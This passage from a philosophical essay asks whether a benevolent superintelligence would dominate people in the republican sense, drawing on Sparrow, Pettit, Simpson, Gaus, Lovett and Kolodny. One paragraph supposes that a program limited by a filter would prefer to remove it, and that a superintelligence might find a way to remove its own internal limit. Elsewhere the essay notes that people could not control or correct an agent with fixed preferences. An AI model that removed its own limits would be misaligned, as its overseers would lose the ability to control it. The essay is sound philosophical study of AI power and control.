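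Sparrow's two claims are hard to combine. A machine that can't come to want to eat people would still be able to eat them if it did want to. If that ability is enough for domination, the better design doesn't help, because it restricts only what the machine can want. If the better design does help, domination must depend on what the machine could do given preferences it can actually have. Sparrow uses could-if-willing to conclude that the first machine dominates people, and something close to could-given-its-preferences to conclude that the second doesn't.

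(Sparrow also doubts that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent. Luck replies that you are, he hopes, incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and you are still an agent.)

Pettit is more consistent. Simpson reports that in 2008 Pettit allowed two kinds of check to remove domination, one from outside the agent and an internal one that disables the agent, as a phobia does. A moral conviction is not enough. Larry is like the agent with the phobia, because he would leave the red sweets alone even if his ranking favoured eating one. Luther is like the agent with the conviction, because he refused on the basis of what he cared about.

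The office programs differ in the same way. Suppose a clerk's work depends on the archive. The program with a filter could not delete the archive even if its ranking favoured deletion, so by Pettit's test it does not dominate the clerk. The program that values the other records at only 12 would never choose deletion, but only its values protect her work, so if it counts as an agent with a will, it dominates her.

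An internal limit can therefore remove domination, but not if the limit consists in what the agent wants. This is awkward for designers, because the kind of limit that counts for Pettit may be less reliable than benevolent preferences. The program with the filter would prefer to remove it whenever a fault spreads, and a superintelligence in the same position might find a way to remove its own. An agent with benevolent preferences would normally protect them.

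It is also doubtful that Pettit's rule should apply to an agent whose will cannot vary. In a passage that Simpson quotes, Pettit explains that a moral conviction is not enough because someone who thinks it wrong to interfere with you may still come to prefer it, out of weakness or malice. That could happen to any human master, but not to an agent whose preferences are fixed, so the reason for the rule does not apply to such an agent.

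Some of the usual signs of domination also disappear. Simpson points out that a slave has good reason to ingratiate himself with his master, and Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly AI for fear that it might turn against them. But if people know that the AI's goodwill can't change, they have no reason to flatter it.

Much depends on what the fixed preferences favour. Suppose the agent is devoted to what it judges to be people's welfare. It will sometimes stop them from doing what they want, and they will have good reason to plead with it. As Sparrow warns, locking in its motives also makes it more likely that its idea of their interests will diverge from their own. These people are at the mercy of its judgement even if its preferences never change.

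Suppose instead that the agent gives people's own choices priority over everything else, in every situation, and is never wrong about what they have chosen. Nobody will then suffer its interference or need its permission. The comparison with slavery is weak here, because a real master can withdraw his permission at any time.

These people would still be unable to control or correct the agent, and their liberty would depend on how its designers happened to build it. A republican can fairly object that free people hold their liberties by right and can enforce them. But that complaint is about their standing, and it is weaker than the slave's. Although the agent has power over them, they are not at its mercy, because it could not come to want to harm them.

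### The general, the masters and the jogger

Other critics think the republican view implies that far too many people are unfree, even when everyone involved is human. Gerald Gaus (2003) imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who spent the 1990s keeping a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of the general, who never did anything to him. But the general had the power to interfere with Gaus's choices, so on the republican view Gaus became freer when the general gave up the missiles. Gaus agreed that he had been less safe than he thought, but found it absurd to say he had been less free.

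Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon reply that domination occurs only between people who have to take each other into account. On their view, a general whom people have never heard of doesn't dominate them, because they don't adjust their plans to suit him. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this reply because people can depend on someone who manipulates their options without their knowledge, and because anyone who found out about the general would have reason to be careful of him. The paper accepts that he makes people unfree and treats the case as evidence of a gap in their institutions, since no one inspects the missiles and only his tastes keep him from launching them.

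According to the same paper, republicans don't have to protect people in possible worlds where the laws of nature or human psychology are very different. This limit doesn't excuse the general, who might have changed his mind any day. But it counts against Sparrow, because if worlds with a very different human psychology are too remote to matter, republicans need a reason to include worlds in which an agent with fixed benevolence turns cruel.

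Simpson's own objection starts with three masters who share a slave. None of them is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together, and all three are kind. Simpson argues that by republican standards they dominate the slave, since only their goodwill protects him. But everyone is in a similar position, because some group could always combine against any one person, and anybody who might protect her could join the group. Even in a society of saints, only their saintliness would stop them, so if goodwill never counts as protection, nobody can be free.

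Republicans can't simply deny that people have powers as a group before they organise, because their theory relies on such a power. On Pettit's account, a state doesn't dominate its citizens as long as they could resist it together. Simpson argues that if citizens have that power, they also have the power to crush any individual. He concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue, and that an internal check on someone's will can sometimes be enough for freedom.

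Lovett and Pettit answer with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, and two of them would like to. They can't do it unless each knows the other is willing and they have a plan for meeting. Asking around is risky, because most neighbours would be appalled. Until the two find each other, they don't have the power to attack her, though they might acquire it.

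By contrast, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. They already had the power to make that customer leave, so they dominated him even if nobody said a word to him.

This reply keeps the republican view from making everyone unfree, but it works better for the jogger than for the slave, whose three masters could easily reach an agreement. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have reason to fear such masters, and attribute this to the probability that they will form a team. The reply doesn't help a friendly superintelligence either, because it needs no partner. Simpson's conclusion might help it. If the goodwill of neighbours can be enough for freedom, it is hard to see why more reliable goodwill from a machine never could be. A republican might answer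 that neighbours are roughly equals, but nobody would be the equal of a superintelligence.

### Power or rank

Kolodny thinks people's real objection is to inequality. According to Pettit, Kolodny's 2023 book replaces domination with *subordination*, the condition of ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Subordination holds only between human beings who have a real relationship. It also requires that the stronger party exercise or welcome the power, or that the weaker party submit to it. Kolodny criticises republicans for worrying about "some counterfactual world" instead of the actual one. Like Simpson, he argues that their view makes domination inescapable.

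Pettit replies that "possible" has two uses here. It is possible *for* someone to interfere with you if he already has the means and whether he does so depends on his will. Such a person dominates you, and his having the means is a fact about the actual world, even if we describe it by saying what he would do if he wanted to. It may also be possible *that* someone who lacks the means will acquire them. He does not yet dominate you, and the possibility is an ordinary risk that should worry you in proportion to its probability.

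Pettit also objects that, on Kolodny's view, goodwill ends subordination too easily. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the law and customs of the time. If Torvald were entirely kind and regretted having this power, Nora's subordination would end, but he would still dominate her until he lost the power. Pettit adds that Kolodny's view could make Nora to blame for her subordination, since she might end it by refusing to submit.

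Pettit is right that a power is an actual feature of whoever has it. The office program has permission to delete files even when it has no wish to use it. But Pettit could say the same of any agent that would succeed if willing, including one that could never be willing. Torvald might wake up angry tomorrow, whereas an agent with fixed benevolence would interfere only if it were a different kind of agent, so Kolodny's complaint about counterfactual worlds is most persuasive for that agent.

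Kolodny's own account has the opposite fault. If subordination holds only between human beings, no machine could subordinate anyone, however much power it had, though its owners could. Kolodny allows that subjection to an "alien power" may also be objectionable, but he thinks subordination is the more serious complaint.

### A loss of freedom without a chance of harm

Whether an agent dominates people and how likely it is to harm them are separate questions.

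| Agent | Chance of interference | Domination, by Pettit's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Kindly master who may turn cruel | 0.1% | Yes |
| Neighbour whom the police would stop | 0.1% | No |
| Superintelligence that will certainly never interfere | 0 | Yes |
| Hostile AI with no access to anything | 0 | No |

If Sparrow is right about the superintelligence, its power is bad for people even though it will never harm them. But he hasn't shown that it is dangerous, so his argument is no reason to raise an estimate of the probability of harm. If domination belongs in the calculation at all, it counts as something bad that is certain from the day the superintelligence has the power.

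The fear that a powerful agent causes is a separate harm from domination. Sparrow notes that people find it hard to make plans while worrying how their superiors will react. This harm, like the burden of the clerk's private copy, depends on what people believe, whereas Pettit holds that a person can be dominated without knowing it.

Better evidence that a machine has good motives lowers the probability of harm but does not reduce the domination, while limiting the machine's power can reduce both. Sparrow therefore calls work on making AI friendly a distraction. That goes too far, because people may end up living with a powerful machine whether or not they should have built it. Lovett and Pettit accept that a slave with a kind master may be better off than one with a cruel master, and that difference may be most of what matters to the slave.

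According to Simpson, some critics think the value of republican freedom depends entirely on how probable interference is over time. If so, a superintelligence that will certainly never interfere takes nothing from anyone. This disagreement is about what freedom is worth, so no test of the machine could settle it. Even someone who sides with Sparrow has to weigh the loss of freedom against the benefits a friendly superintelligence might provide, such as cures for diseases. Sparrow thinks these benefits would have to be spectacular, but he allows that in some circumstances people might be right to agree to become an AI's pets.
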